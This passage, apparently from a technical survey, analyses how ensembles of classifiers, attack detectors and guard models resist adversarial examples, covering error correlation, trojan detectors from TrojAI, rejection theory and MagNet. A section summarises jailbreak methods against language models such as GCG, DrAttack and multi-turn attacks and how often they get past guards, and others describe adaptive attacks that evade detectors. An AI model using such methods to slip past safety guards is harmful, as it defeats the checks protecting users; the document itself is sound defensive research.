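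Each attack detector needs two weights, because a flag and the absence of a flag are not equally strong evidence. The detectors described earlier flag 70% of attacked inputs and 5% of clean ones. A flag is therefore 14 times as likely on an attacked input as on a clean one, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 14. The absence of a flag multiplies them by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32.

The calculation must also include how common attacks are. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the odds of an attack start at 1 to 999. Three flags from independent detectors raise them to 2,744 to 999, so an attack is more likely than not. If only two of the three detectors flag the input, the odds are about 1 to 16. A system that weighted missed attacks and false alarms equally would therefore reject an input only if all three detectors flagged it. If missed attacks did more damage, fewer flags would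 justify a rejection.

Weights are based on the members' accuracies, which an attack can change. Suppose a developer sets weights for accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, and an attack then cuts the best member's accuracy to 20%. The weighted vote still follows that member and is right 20% of the time, while an equal vote would be right 45.6% of the time. The plain majority vote needs no tuning once the members are trained, which Kuncheva and Rodríguez consider a great asset.

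### What overlapping errors can do

Everything so far assumes independent errors. Without that assumption, the members' accuracies don't determine the majority's accuracy. Three members that are each right 60% of the time give a majority accuracy of 64.8% if their errors are independent, but it could be anywhere from 40% to 90% if they are not.

Both extremes are easy to construct with ten inputs and three members, A, B and C. Each member is right on six inputs, so there are 18 correct votes to distribute. The majority is right on an input when at least two members are right.

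The best result requires that no input get more correct votes than it needs. A and B are right on inputs 1 to 3, A and C on inputs 4 to 6, and B and C on inputs 7 to 9. All three are wrong on input 10, so the majority is right on nine of the ten inputs.

The majority does worst when as many correct votes as possible are wasted. All three members are right on inputs 1 to 4, where two correct votes would have been enough. Only one member is right on each of the other six inputs: A on 5 and 6, B on 7 and 8, and C on 9 and 10. The majority is therefore right on four inputs, while each member is right on six.

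| How the members' errors overlap | Correlation between two members | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | −0.25 | 90% |
| Independent errors | 0 | 64.8% |
| Worst case | 0.17 | 40% |
| Identical members | 1 | 60% |

The correlation here, one of the diversity measures that Liu and colleagues list, compares how often two members are right or wrong together with how often only one of them is right. It doesn't determine the vote's accuracy, since the worst case has a much lower correlation than identical members do. A developer who chose the three members with the lowest positive correlation could end up with the worst possible vote.

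Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, study these limits and conclude that dependent classifiers can be dramatically more accurate combined than individually. Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, find that the largest improvement requires every pair of members to have the same negative dependence, as in the best case above. They also find that negative dependence helps but has no simple relationship with accuracy.

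However, Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, call negative dependence very unlikely in real classification problems. One reason to expect positive dependence instead is that, according to *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015), well-trained classifiers tend to make similar predictions.

A majority can also fail to beat its best member because some inputs are harder than others for every member. Suppose three members are each right on 95% of easy attacked images and 25% of hard ones, and half the images are of each kind. Each member's overall accuracy is 60%. Even if the members' errors on any given image are independent, the majority is right on 99.3% of the easy images and 15.6% of the hard ones, so its overall accuracy is only 57.5%. Adding more members would bring it closer to 50%, since the vote would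 get almost all the easy images right and almost all the hard ones wrong.

Shared errors also undermine log-odds weights. If the two weaker members of the ensemble with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 80% are copies of each other, their votes decide every majority, and the majority's accuracy falls from 92.8% to 80%. The weighted vote is also 80% accurate because it counts the copies' shared evidence twice.

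### Correlated gradients

*Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (Wu, Chow and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula that links correlation to vulnerability to attack for ensembles that average their members' losses. It defines an ensemble's vulnerability as the largest change in its loss that an attacker can cause within the budget, averaged over inputs. For very small budgets, this is proportional to the length of the loss's gradient.

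The ensemble's gradient is the average of its members' gradients. If those point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel out, and a small change that raises every member's loss raises each one more slowly than an attack on that member alone would. If they all point the same way, averaging changes nothing. For N members whose gradients have a typical size of σ and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the vulnerability is proportional to

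$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

When the members' gradients are uncorrelated, vulnerability falls as one over the square root of N, so four members halve it and nine cut it to a third. When the gradients are perfectly correlated, it stays at σ for any N. At a correlation of 0.5, nine members reduce it by only about 25%, and adding more can't bring the reduction above about 29%.

The formula has a narrower scope than the 1/√N rule may suggest. It measures how much the loss changes, not whether the label changes, and it does not cover majority votes. Wu and colleagues also assume that each member's gradients average to zero because training has converged. But convergence concerns the gradient with respect to the model's weights, while an attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input.

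The members must also be equally vulnerable. Suppose one member has a gradient of size 1 and three others have gradients of size 3, all uncorrelated. Their average has a size of about 1.3, so the ensemble is more vulnerable than its best member, just as a majority can be less accurate than its best member.

Wu and colleagues attacked one ensemble member at a time. The members were models that locate and label objects in photographs, and the score, mean average precision, measures both. An attack with a budget of 8/255 cut the score of one model, SSD512, from 73.11% to 1.20%. An ensemble of SSD512 and one other model scored 40.00% on the same attack, and adding a third model raised this to 65.93%. The attack transferred poorly to the other members. But Wu and colleagues don't report the other members' own scores on the attacked images, so we can't tell whether the ensemble beat its best member.

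### Majorities of near-optimal models

Developers can usually choose among many models that are almost equally accurate. A Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is within a small tolerance of the best one's, typically one to three percentage points. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about majority votes among such models under attack in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

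Their theorem for independent errors assumes that the attack fools each of k members with a probability of at most p, where p is below one half. The chance that it fools the majority is then at most

$$\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^k$$

The bound on the probability that a majority is fooled shrinks exponentially as the ensemble grows. If each member is fooled 30% of the time, the bound is 77% for three members and 1.2% for 51. The bound is very loose for small ensembles. For three members, the exact probability is 21.6%.

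The other theorem allows the errors of any two members to have a correlation of up to ρ. The bound becomes

$$\frac{v}{v + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p\right)^2} \quad \text{with} \quad v = p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Here v is an upper limit on the variance of the share of members that the attack fools. As members are added, v shrinks only towards p(1 − p)ρ, so the bound levels off above zero. With p at 30% and ρ at 0.1, it never falls below 34%, so it can't guarantee that even a huge ensemble is harder to fool than one of its members. Setting the limit of the bound equal to p shows how little correlation the guarantee tolerates. The bound eventually drops below p only if

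$$\rho < \left(\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}-p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

This means a correlation below about 0.08 for p = 30% and below about 0.20 for p = 10%. An actual ensemble may do better than its bound, but in the earlier example, a correlation of 0.17 reduces accuracy from 60% to 40%.

Hsu and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that the failures of sufficiently diverse models "might be treated as largely independent events". Their other results give reason to doubt this for models picked at random from a Rashomon set, which is a set of near-optimal models. They show that a model's accuracy on the attacked inputs can exceed the attacked model's by at most the rate at which the two disagree on those inputs. If they disagree on 10% of the inputs, for example, their accuracies can't differ by more than ten percentage points.

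Their experiments on small decision trees show the same pattern. They attacked the most accurate tree and tested the other trees on the resulting adversarial examples. Trees whose predictions on clean data resembled the attacked tree's tended to fail with it, while the most robust trees had very different predictions. Carefully selecting dissimilar trees should therefore give less correlated errors than selecting at random, though the errors would still be some way from independent.

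The attacked tree can also violate the condition that every member is fooled less than half the time. If an attack always fools one of three members and fools each of the other two independently 30% of the time, the majority fails whenever either of those two is fooled. This happens 51% of the time, so the ensemble is fooled much more often than either of the two unattacked members. Hsu and colleagues' experiments don't show how a vote would perform, because they reported the adversarial accuracy of the best tree in each group they tested.

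### Condorcet and the TrojAI detectors

TrojAI was a programme for finding trojans, run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. A trojan is hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model and later activates with a trigger. TrojAI's detectors inspect whole models and the attack detectors in a mixed ensemble inspect individual inputs, but combining detectors of either kind raises the same questions.

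The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), uses Condorcet's jury theorem to argue that the chance of finding a trojan should approach one as more detectors are combined. Since detectors differ in quality, the report cites a later extension of the theorem to voters who are better than chance on average. Even the extended theorem concerns what happens as the number of voters grows, and it doesn't guarantee that a small ensemble will beat its best member.

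Reese and colleagues tested the idea in nine rounds, each with 5 to 20 detectors. They trained two kinds of statistical model to combine the detectors' confidence scores, rather than giving each detector an equal vote. They scored the results by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and is better when lower. On held-out data, a combination came first in five rounds and a single detector in the other four. In the named entity recognition round, a combination scored 0.188 and the best single detector 0.322. In the question answering round, the best single detector scored 0.399 and the combinations 0.483 and 0.701.

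Reese and colleagues conclude that single detectors are more reliable for now. Between the test data and the held-out data, the best single detector's score changed by about 14% on average, compared with 51% and 60% for the two combinations. They suspect overfitting and suggest that correlation between detectors may contribute to it.

The average correlation between two detectors' confidence scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across the rounds and datasets. These figures are weaker evidence of shared errors than they seem, because accurate detectors agree whenever they are both right. For example, if half of the models contain trojans, the outputs of two yes-or-no detectors that are each right 90% of the time have a correlation of 0.64 even when their errors are independent.

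The origin of the detectors is better evidence about whether their errors were independent. Reese and colleagues counted every submission as a separate detector, including successive versions from the same team. In the second round, the five detectors that individually did best on the test data all came from one team, so they are unlikely to have made independent errors.

Liu and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to expect completely uncorrelated errors, even from networks trained separately on ImageNet, because all the networks have learned from the same images. They maintain that an ensemble's expected error will still be no higher than its members' average. This is reasonable for averaged predictions but not true of majority votes. The ensemble with 60% accurate members and a 40% accurate majority vote is a counterexample.

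### How much of the expected gain a vote realises

If independence fails, it helps to know how badly. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, propose a measure that they call redundancy effectiveness:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the vote} - \text{average accuracy of the members}}{\text{accuracy expected under independence} - \text{average accuracy of the members}}$$

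A value of 1 means that the vote gains as much as it would with independent errors, and 0 means that it gains nothing. For three members with an accuracy of 60%, a vote with independent errors would add 4.8 percentage points. If their vote were right 62% of the time, the effectiveness would be 2/4.8, or about 0.42. In the example with easy and hard images, it would be about −0.5, because the vote is less accurate than its average member.

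Nogueira and colleagues applied the measure to programs that twelve language models wrote to solve 224 programming problems in five programming languages. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and three or five programs voted on the outcome of each test. No attacker was involved, so the numbers don't carry over to adversarial examples, but the study directly measures how much separately produced members share errors.

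The average program solved 88% of the problems, while votes among three programs solved 90% and votes among five solved 91%. The effectiveness, or the share achieved of the gain that independence would have allowed, was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five. When all the programs came from the same language model, it dropped to 0.27 and 0.24. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference. The most complementary pair of language models reached 0.59 and 0.69, which suggests that the choice of members matters much more than their number.

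Failures that look different can have the same cause. For one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 distinct patterns of failed tests among 34 faulty programs, but most of the programs contained the same basic mistake. They also found that programs shared failures more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest or smallest allowed values. If classifiers behave similarly, testing them on clean images would understate how much their errors depend on each other under attack.

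The measure estimates the gain under independence as if all tests were equally difficult, so a low score can reflect hard tests as well as shared faults. A designer who only wants to know whether voting helps doesn't need to separate these two causes.

A more serious limitation is that the measure compares the vote with the average member. An ensemble with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% and independent errors has an effectiveness of exactly 1, because its vote is right 79.2% of the time and its average member 70%. The vote is still less accurate than the 90% member alone. In the programming study, the best combination of models also did worse than the best single model, solving 97% of the problems compared with 98%.

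When an ensemble has three members that cast yes-or-no votes, a developer can use attacked inputs to check whether the majority beats the best member. The developer counts how often the other two members correctly overrule the best member and how often they wrongly overrule it. The majority is more accurate if the correct overrulings outnumber the wrong ones, whether or not the members' errors are independent.

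## One detector joined to one robust classifier

The smallest mixed ensemble has one detector and one robust classifier. The usual rule is to reject whatever the detector flags and give the classifier's label to everything else. How well this works depends on the share of the classifier's errors that the detector catches, which can't be worked out from either member's own score.

### A formula for the pair

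Let R be the classifier's robust accuracy and T the detector's detection rate, both measured on the same attacked inputs. The pair succeeds on an attacked input if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector flags it. System robust accuracy, S, is therefore R plus the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels and the detector flags. If c is the share of the classifier's errors that the detector flags, then

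$$S = R + (1-R)\,c$$

With independent errors, the detector flags the classifier's errors as often as it flags everything else, so c equals T and

$$S = R + (1-R)\,T$$

Yun and colleagues, who developed the layer-inconsistency detector described earlier, derive both results. They also show that, whatever the dependence, S is at least the larger of R and T and at most R + T or 100%, whichever is lower.

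By this measure, adding a detector can't make the system worse on attacked inputs, because the term added to R is never negative. Even a detector that flags images at random produces a gain, so the gain means little without the detector's false-alarm rate.

### How the layer-inconsistency detector scores an image

The detector of Yun and colleagues combines two scores. Recovery testing uses the helper networks that reconstruct a classifier's earlier features from its last ones. Let e_k be the squared reconstruction error at layer k, and K the number of layers reconstructed. The score is

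$$RT = \big(\log K - H(\text{softmax}(e))\big)\cdot \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e_k\Big)$$

The softmax function turns the errors into shares that add up to one. H is the entropy of those shares, which reaches its maximum of log K when all the shares are equal. The first factor is therefore zero when the errors are equal across layers, and it grows as they concentrate in a few. The second factor is the average size of the errors.

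The average size of the errors matters more for detection than their concentration, although the detector was designed around the idea that attacks cause a few large jumps. Yun and colleagues measured the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. Removing the size factor lowered this chance by an average of ten percentage points over five attacks, compared with one point for the concentration factor.

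Logit-layer testing applies G learned transformations to the image. For each one, it compares the change in the classifier's output, Δℓ, with the change in its internal features, Δz. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is

$$LT = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big[\log(H_p\,\Delta\ell_g) - \log \Delta z_g\big]$$

Here H_p is the entropy of the classifier's label probabilities, so an image on which the classifier is unsure scores higher.

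The detector then uses each score's percentile among clean images to convert it to a standard normal value, and adds the squares of the two values. A score at the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96 and adds 3.84 to the total. Squaring means that unusually low scores also count as suspicious. If the two scores were independent on clean images, a threshold of about 6 would give a 5% false-alarm rate, but Yun and colleagues set the threshold from data.

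The first test paired the detector with a CIFAR-10 classifier that had no adversarial training. Under PGD at a budget of 8/255, the classifier labelled no attacked images correctly, while the detector flagged 99.27% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The classifier labelled some images correctly under two other fixed attacks, so those results can be compared with the formula for independent errors. For a one-step attack, the formula predicts a system robust accuracy of 88.7%, and the measured value was 90.8%. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the predicted value is 95.0% and the measured value was 96.1%. In both cases, the detector flagged images the classifier got wrong somewhat more often than images it got right.

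An adaptive attack reversed the picture. Yun and colleagues had the attacker minimise

$$-\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y) + \lambda\, RLT(x+\delta)$$

where RLT is the detector's combined score and λ sets how much effort goes into evading it. At the same false-alarm rate of 5%, the pair's score fell to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on λ. These figures count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

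### Three adversarially trained classifiers

The more relevant test for a mixed ensemble paired the detector with three adversarially trained classifiers, under what Yun and colleagues call "the reported adaptive attack". The table gives their results. Two further columns, calculated from those results, show how often the detector flagged images that the classifier mislabelled and how often it flagged images labelled correctly.

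| Classifier alone (R) | Detection rate (T) | Predicted under independence | Measured system robust accuracy | Classifier's errors flagged | Correctly labelled images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.84% | 72.13% | 74.03% | 77.44% | 75.8% | 22.4% |
| 12.71% | 63.74% | 68.34% | 74.57% | 70.9% | 14.8% |
| 55.88% | 73.03% | 88.10% | 83.08% | 61.7% | 82.0% |

The pairs with weak classifiers scored above the prediction, and the pair with the most robust classifier scored five points below it. The weak pairs are poor evidence about defences anyone would want to use, because their classifiers mislabel around nine in ten attacked images. Their low R also keeps the score close to T. The pair with the weakest classifier could only have scored between 72.1% and 79.0%, while the pair with the most robust one could have scored anywhere from 73.0% to 100%, and its measured score was in the lower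 half of that range.

When paired with the most robust classifier, the detector flagged 82% of the attacked images that the classifier still labeled correctly, but only 62% of those it mislabeled. This may be because an image that keeps its correct label through a full attack has been changed a lot, which makes the attack easier to detect. An image already close to the boundary between two classes needs only a small change to be mislabeled, so the attack leaves less trace. Yun and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and three classifiers are too few to establish a trend.

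Most of the 83.08% comes from rejections. The pair rejected 73.03% of the attacked images and labelled only 10.05% correctly, whereas the classifier alone labelled 55.88% correctly. Of the roughly 27 in 100 attacked images that the pair accepted, it labelled about 10 correctly, or 37%. On attacked images, a label that has passed the detector is therefore less reliable than one from the classifier alone.

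Yun and colleagues don't give the false-alarm rate for this test, so readers can't tell what share of clean images the detector wrongly flagged to achieve the 27-point gain. The omission is serious because the rate strongly affects the score under adaptive attack. In the test with the ordinary classifier, allowing 50% false alarms instead of 5% raised the pair's score from 20.7% to 68.5% at the same λ.

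In another of their tests, again with an adversarially trained classifier, the pair scored between 93.3% and 93.6% at a stated false alarm rate of 5%. This score again counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, which could explain much of the difference from 83%. Yun and colleagues don't report how the classifier did on its own in this test, so the detector's contribution is unknown. The score was lowest at λ = 1, the largest value they tried, so larger values might have lowered it further. They list stronger attacks on the detector as future work.

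The same test shows why a detector's performance on its own is a poor guide to its value in a pair. Yun and colleagues also report results for two older detectors at a false-alarm rate of 25%. The two scored almost the same when paired with an ordinary classifier (19.0% and 19.5%), but with an adversarially trained classifier one scored 75.1% and the other 93.2%.

### What false alarms cost when attacks are rare

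Adding the detector at a false-alarm rate of 5% reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy on clean images from 92.49% to 88.70%. This loss of 3.8 points is smaller than the 4.6 expected if false alarms were independent of the classifier's errors, because the false alarms fell more often than chance on images that the classifier would have mislabelled anyway.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on p, the share of inputs that are attacks. Yun and colleagues define overall accuracy as

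$$A = (1-p)\cdot \text{clean accuracy} + p\cdot \text{system robust accuracy}$$

In their test with the one-step attack, the classifier alone had a clean accuracy of 92.49% and a robust accuracy of 25.75%. Adding the detector, set to 1% false alarms, changed these to 91.77% and 71.43%. If one input in a hundred is an attack, the detector lowers overall accuracy from 91.82% to 91.57%. It raises overall accuracy only when attacks make up more than about 1.6% of inputs. With the detector set to 10% false alarms, clean accuracy was 84.60% and robust accuracy was 97.26%, so attacks would have to make up more than about 10% of inputs for the detector to raise overall accuracy.

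These break-even points hold if rejecting a clean image does as much harm as accepting a wrong label. If a wrong label on an attacked image did ten times as much harm, the break-even point at 1% false alarms would fall to about 0.16%.

For developers who don't know how common attacks are, Yun and colleagues suggest choosing the setting with the highest product of clean accuracy and system robust accuracy. Overall accuracy can't fall below this product at any value of p. In the one-step test, this rule selects the setting with 10% false alarms, which guarantees overall accuracy of at least 82.28%. But if attacks make up only 1% of inputs, overall accuracy at that setting is 84.73%, seven points lower than with no detector. If the developer can assume that attacks make up at most 1% of inputs, a refined version of the rule selects the setting with 1% false alarms.

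The false-alarm rate holds only for clean images like those used to set the threshold. A threshold meant to flag 5% of clean images flagged 35% of images with random noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Setting a new threshold on images of the same kind brought both rates back to about 5%, so a developer has to know in advance what ordinary inputs will look like.

### What Tramèr's theorem allows

Tramèr proved that if a classifier with a detector is robust at distance ε, then there is an ordinary classifier that is robust at ε/2, though it may take too much computation to run. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a given number of errors in a message can correct half as many, because its valid messages must be far enough apart.

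He also proves the converse, which shows that some gain from rejection is possible in principle. The system starts with a classifier that is robust at ε/2. For each input, it searches within ε/2 for another input that gets a different label, and rejects the original if it finds one. If an attacker moves an image by ε and the system accepts the result, every point within ε/2 of the attacked image gets the same label. One of those points is halfway back to the clean image, within the distance at which the classifier is robust, so the label must be correct.

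Clean accuracy falls to about the classifier's robust accuracy at distance ε/2, because the system accepts a clean image only if the classifier gives the same label to every input within that distance of it.

The factor of two also appears among certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr compares a classifier that has a certified robust accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255 with a system that can reject inputs and has 37% at 8/255. When both distances are doubled, the classifier has 33% at 8/255 and the system that can reject inputs has 32% at 16/255.

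To apply the theorem to a detector's published results, Tramèr starts from 100% and subtracts the false-alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's error rate on clean images. For the layer-inconsistency detector under PGD, this gives 100 − 5 − 0.73 − 7.51, or about 86.8% at 8/255. If PGD were the worst possible attack, the theorem would imply a classifier with 86.8% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier Tramèr tested at that distance reached 79%, and the network behind the detector had no adversarial training. There was therefore good reason to expect that an adaptive attack would do much better than PGD, and the one Yun and colleagues ran did.

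The pair with the most robust classifier passes this check more easily. Its 83.08% is an upper limit on its score under Tramèr's strict definition, which also requires the system to accept and correctly label the clean image. If the attack's budget was 8/255, as in the other adaptive tests, the implied classifier would score at most 83% at 4/255. The best model of Huang and colleagues scores between 72% and 92% at that distance, so the claim is not extraordinary. Passing the check doesn't confirm the result, because a stronger attack could still lower the score.

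The theorem doesn't establish whether a practical detector can achieve the gain that the converse allows, because the search for a nearby input with a different label is as hard as the one in the original construction. It also requires a proper measure of distance, in which going from one image to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Adversarial patches, which replace a block of pixels, are usually measured by their size, which doesn't meet this requirement. Tramèr's definition also counts any rejection of a changed input as a success, however small the change.

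### Classifiers that learn when to reject

A developer can also train a single model to do both jobs. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) describes several such methods. One of them, CCAT, trains the classifier to be less confident on attacked images and rejects inputs when its confidence is low. Another trains the classifier and learns which inputs to reject at the same time. ATRO (Kato and colleagues, 2020) adds a rejection option to adversarial training. Chen and colleagues object that work of this kind assigns no penalty to rejecting a changed input.

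On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy of 75.50% by Tramèr's definition. Yet for 99.30% of the test images, some change of 0.02 or less, a twentieth of the budget, made the model reject the image. The model could have labelled many of these changed images correctly.

These are worst-case changes, so a little dust on the lens wouldn't necessarily cause a rejection. But an attacker could disrupt the system with almost no effort. Chen and colleagues point out that if a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person might have to take over.

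Chen and colleagues propose penalising each rejection according to how much the attacker changed the image. Rejecting a clean image carries the same penalty as mislabelling it, and the penalty never rises as the change gets larger. In one version, it falls steadily to zero at the attacker's full budget. In another, every rejection up to a fraction α of the budget counts as an error, and rejections beyond that carry no penalty. Setting α to 0 gives Tramèr's definition, in which a rejection is an error only if the image is clean, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary robust accuracy, in which every rejection is an error. They recommend reporting the score for every α from 0 to 1, because the developer may not know how serious a rejection will be in use.

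Their main theorem shows how quickly the benefit of rejection shrinks once small changes count. It applies to tasks with two classes. Take any classifier and reject every input within δε of the boundary between the classes. The resulting system's error rate is at most the original classifier's error rate at a budget of

$$\epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha+\delta)\,\epsilon,\; (1-\delta)\,\epsilon\}$$

The designer chooses δ, and the best choice makes the two terms equal. This gives δ = (1 − α)/2 and

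$$\epsilon' = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\epsilon$$

With a budget of 8/255, the classifier only has to be robust at 4/255 if rejecting a changed input never counts as an error, which matches Tramèr's result. It has to be robust at 5/255 if rejections count as errors for changes up to a quarter of the budget, and at 6/255 if they count for changes up to half the budget. If every rejection counts as an error, it has to be robust at the full 8/255, and the option to reject doesn't help. Much of a detector's apparent benefit therefore depends on not counting rejections of slightly changed inputs as errors. Chen and colleagues show that no system can beat the bound on every possible task, though a system may beat it on real data.

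CPR, a training method based on this idea, rejects inputs on which the model's predictions are inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the total loss from wrong labels and rejections by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods. The reduction held under adaptive attacks, including types not used in training, and for different ways of penalizing rejections.

### Guard models in front of language models

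Many chatbots use the same kind of pair. Developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests, and attackers write prompts, called jailbreaks, that get it to comply anyway. A guard model is a separate detector that reads the prompt, the answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. In *SoK*, a review of such guards, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out that a jailbreak works only if the guard allows it and the language model still produces harmful content.

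Here the language model takes the place of the robust classifier, and a refusal is its correct output. If the guard's errors and the model's errors are independent, the joint attack success rate is the success rate without the guard multiplied by the share of attacks that the guard lets through. This is the earlier formula for the pair, written in terms of failures: 1 − S = (1 − R)(1 − T).

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports all three rates for several guards in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The table shows the paper's figures for Llama Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, when it reads only the prompt. The product column is calculated from the two columns before it.

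| Attack | Success without guard | Share of attacks the guard lets through | Product | Measured joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by people | 7.80% | 56.20% | 4.38% | 6.10% |
| GCG: adds a string found by using gradients | 13.00% | 38.00% | 4.94% | 10.00% |
| AutoDAN: evolves readable prompts | 2.00% | 47.00% | 0.94% | 2.00% |
| DrAttack: splits a request into harmless-looking parts | 10.00% | 84.00% | 8.40% | 10.00% |
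| MultiJail: uses other languages | 4.44% | 95.24% | 4.23% | 4.44% |
| ActorAttack: spreads a request over several turns | 22.66% | 99.83% | 22.62% | 22.67% |

The measured rate is higher than the product for every attack, and for GCG it is twice as high. Zhang and colleagues follow the setup of Wang and colleagues, which lists 100 prompts for this attack. The guard blocked 62 of them, but the number of successful jailbreaks fell only from 13 to 10. The language model would have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway. If the guard had blocked 62 prompts at random, 10 or more of the 13 successful jailbreaks would have got through only about three times in a thousand.

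Two other guards, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, show a similar but less regular pattern when they read only the prompt. Across the three guards and six attacks, the measured rate is higher than the product of the two separate rates in 13 of 18 cases, so multiplying them would usually have made the pair look safer than it was. Many of the differences are small, and some are due to only one or two prompts. A likely reason for the pattern is that some jailbreaks are harder for both the guard and the language model to recognise as harmful.

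This overlap matters less when the guard lets very few attacks through, because the joint success rate can't be higher than the share of attacks that pass the guard. Zhang and colleagues' guard, SelfGrader, let through 2.51% of attacks on average, and 0.11% succeeded. SelfGrader prompts a language model to rate how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 100. It averages all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, rather than using the number the model writes. It then does the same for how harmless the prompt is, and combines the two ratings.

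By default, SelfGrader uses the language model it protects as the guard. In the developers' own tests, the model acting as guard usually flagged attack prompts that it would otherwise have answered. These results suggest that a network's errors can depend on the task it is given.

False alarms remain the main drawback. SelfGrader blocked 1.91% of harmless prompts on average, but the rate rose to 29.26% when Zhang and colleagues removed the rating for harmlessness. QGuard, another guard in their comparison, stopped every attack but also blocked nearly every harmless prompt.

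A guard can also read the answer instead of the prompt, which gives it different evidence from what the language model had. GuardReasoner reduced the success rate of DrAttack, an attack that hides its purpose in the prompt, from 10% to 8% when it read the prompt and to 3% when it read the answer. Reading the prompt worked better against GCG, with an attack success rate of 0%, compared with 4% when the guard read the answer.

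## Ensembles with several members of both kinds

A system with more than two members can look for several signs of an attack and can try to repair a suspicious input instead of rejecting it. The main examples date from 2017 to 2023, and most protect image classifiers. Their published scores are often above 90%, but most come from fixed attacks on a single unprotected classifier.

### MagNet: three uses of an autoencoder

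An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained autoencoders on clean images only, so they reconstruct ordinary images well and tend to pull an altered image back towards something ordinary. MagNet uses them in three ways:

- One kind of detector measures the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the image x and its reconstruction AE(x). It flags the image if the error is above a threshold.
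- Another kind runs the classifier f on both x and AE(x), and flags the image if the two sets of label probabilities differ too much.
- The reformer passes AE(x) to the classifier in place of x, in the hope that reconstruction has removed the attacker's change.

The second kind of detector measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \quad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

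P and Q are the classifier's probabilities for x and AE(x), and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero when P and Q are identical. Classifiers often give one label nearly all the probability, which hides small differences. Meng and Chen therefore divide the classifier's raw scores by 10 or 40 before turning them into probabilities.

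MagNet rejects an image if any detector flags it. Otherwise, the classifier labels the reconstructed image. The version for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has two reconstruction-error detectors. The CIFAR-10 version has one reconstruction-error detector and two divergence detectors.

The defence lowered clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The designers set the three CIFAR-10 thresholds to flag at most 0.5%, 1% and 1% of clean validation images, so false alarms should account for at most about 2.5 of the 3.8 points lost. The rest probably comes from the reformer, which can distort a clean image. In another test, reformers alone lowered clean accuracy to about 89%.

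The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The last column is system robust accuracy, so it counts rejections as successes.

| Attack | Budget | Classifier alone | With MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, ℓ∞ | 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| One-step, ℓ∞ | 0.050 | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Multi-step, ℓ∞ | 0.010 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Multi-step, ℓ∞ | 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Multi-step, ℓ2 | 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
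| Multi-step, ℓ2 | 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest class boundary | – | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | – | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ | – | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ0 (number of changed pixels) | – | 0.0% | 77.5% |

On MNIST, MagNet scored above 99% on nine of ten attacks and 92.0% on the other. Some of those attacks were very weak, though. Under the mildest, the unprotected classifier still labelled 96.8% of the images correctly.

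Larger changes to an image often raised MagNet's score. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting that controls how far past the class boundary the attacker pushes an image. At low settings, the image stays close to ordinary images and the reformer can usually restore it, while at high settings the detectors catch it. At settings in between, the reformer has begun to fail and the detectors are not yet effective, so MagNet's score on CIFAR-10 dips, though it stays above 80%.

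The detectors and the reformer therefore tend to fail on different images, as a designer would want. But the attacker controls the attack's setting and can choose one where the system's performance dips. Meng and Chen chart the members' separate performance only for this attack, so the system's score can't be compared with its best member's on the other nine.

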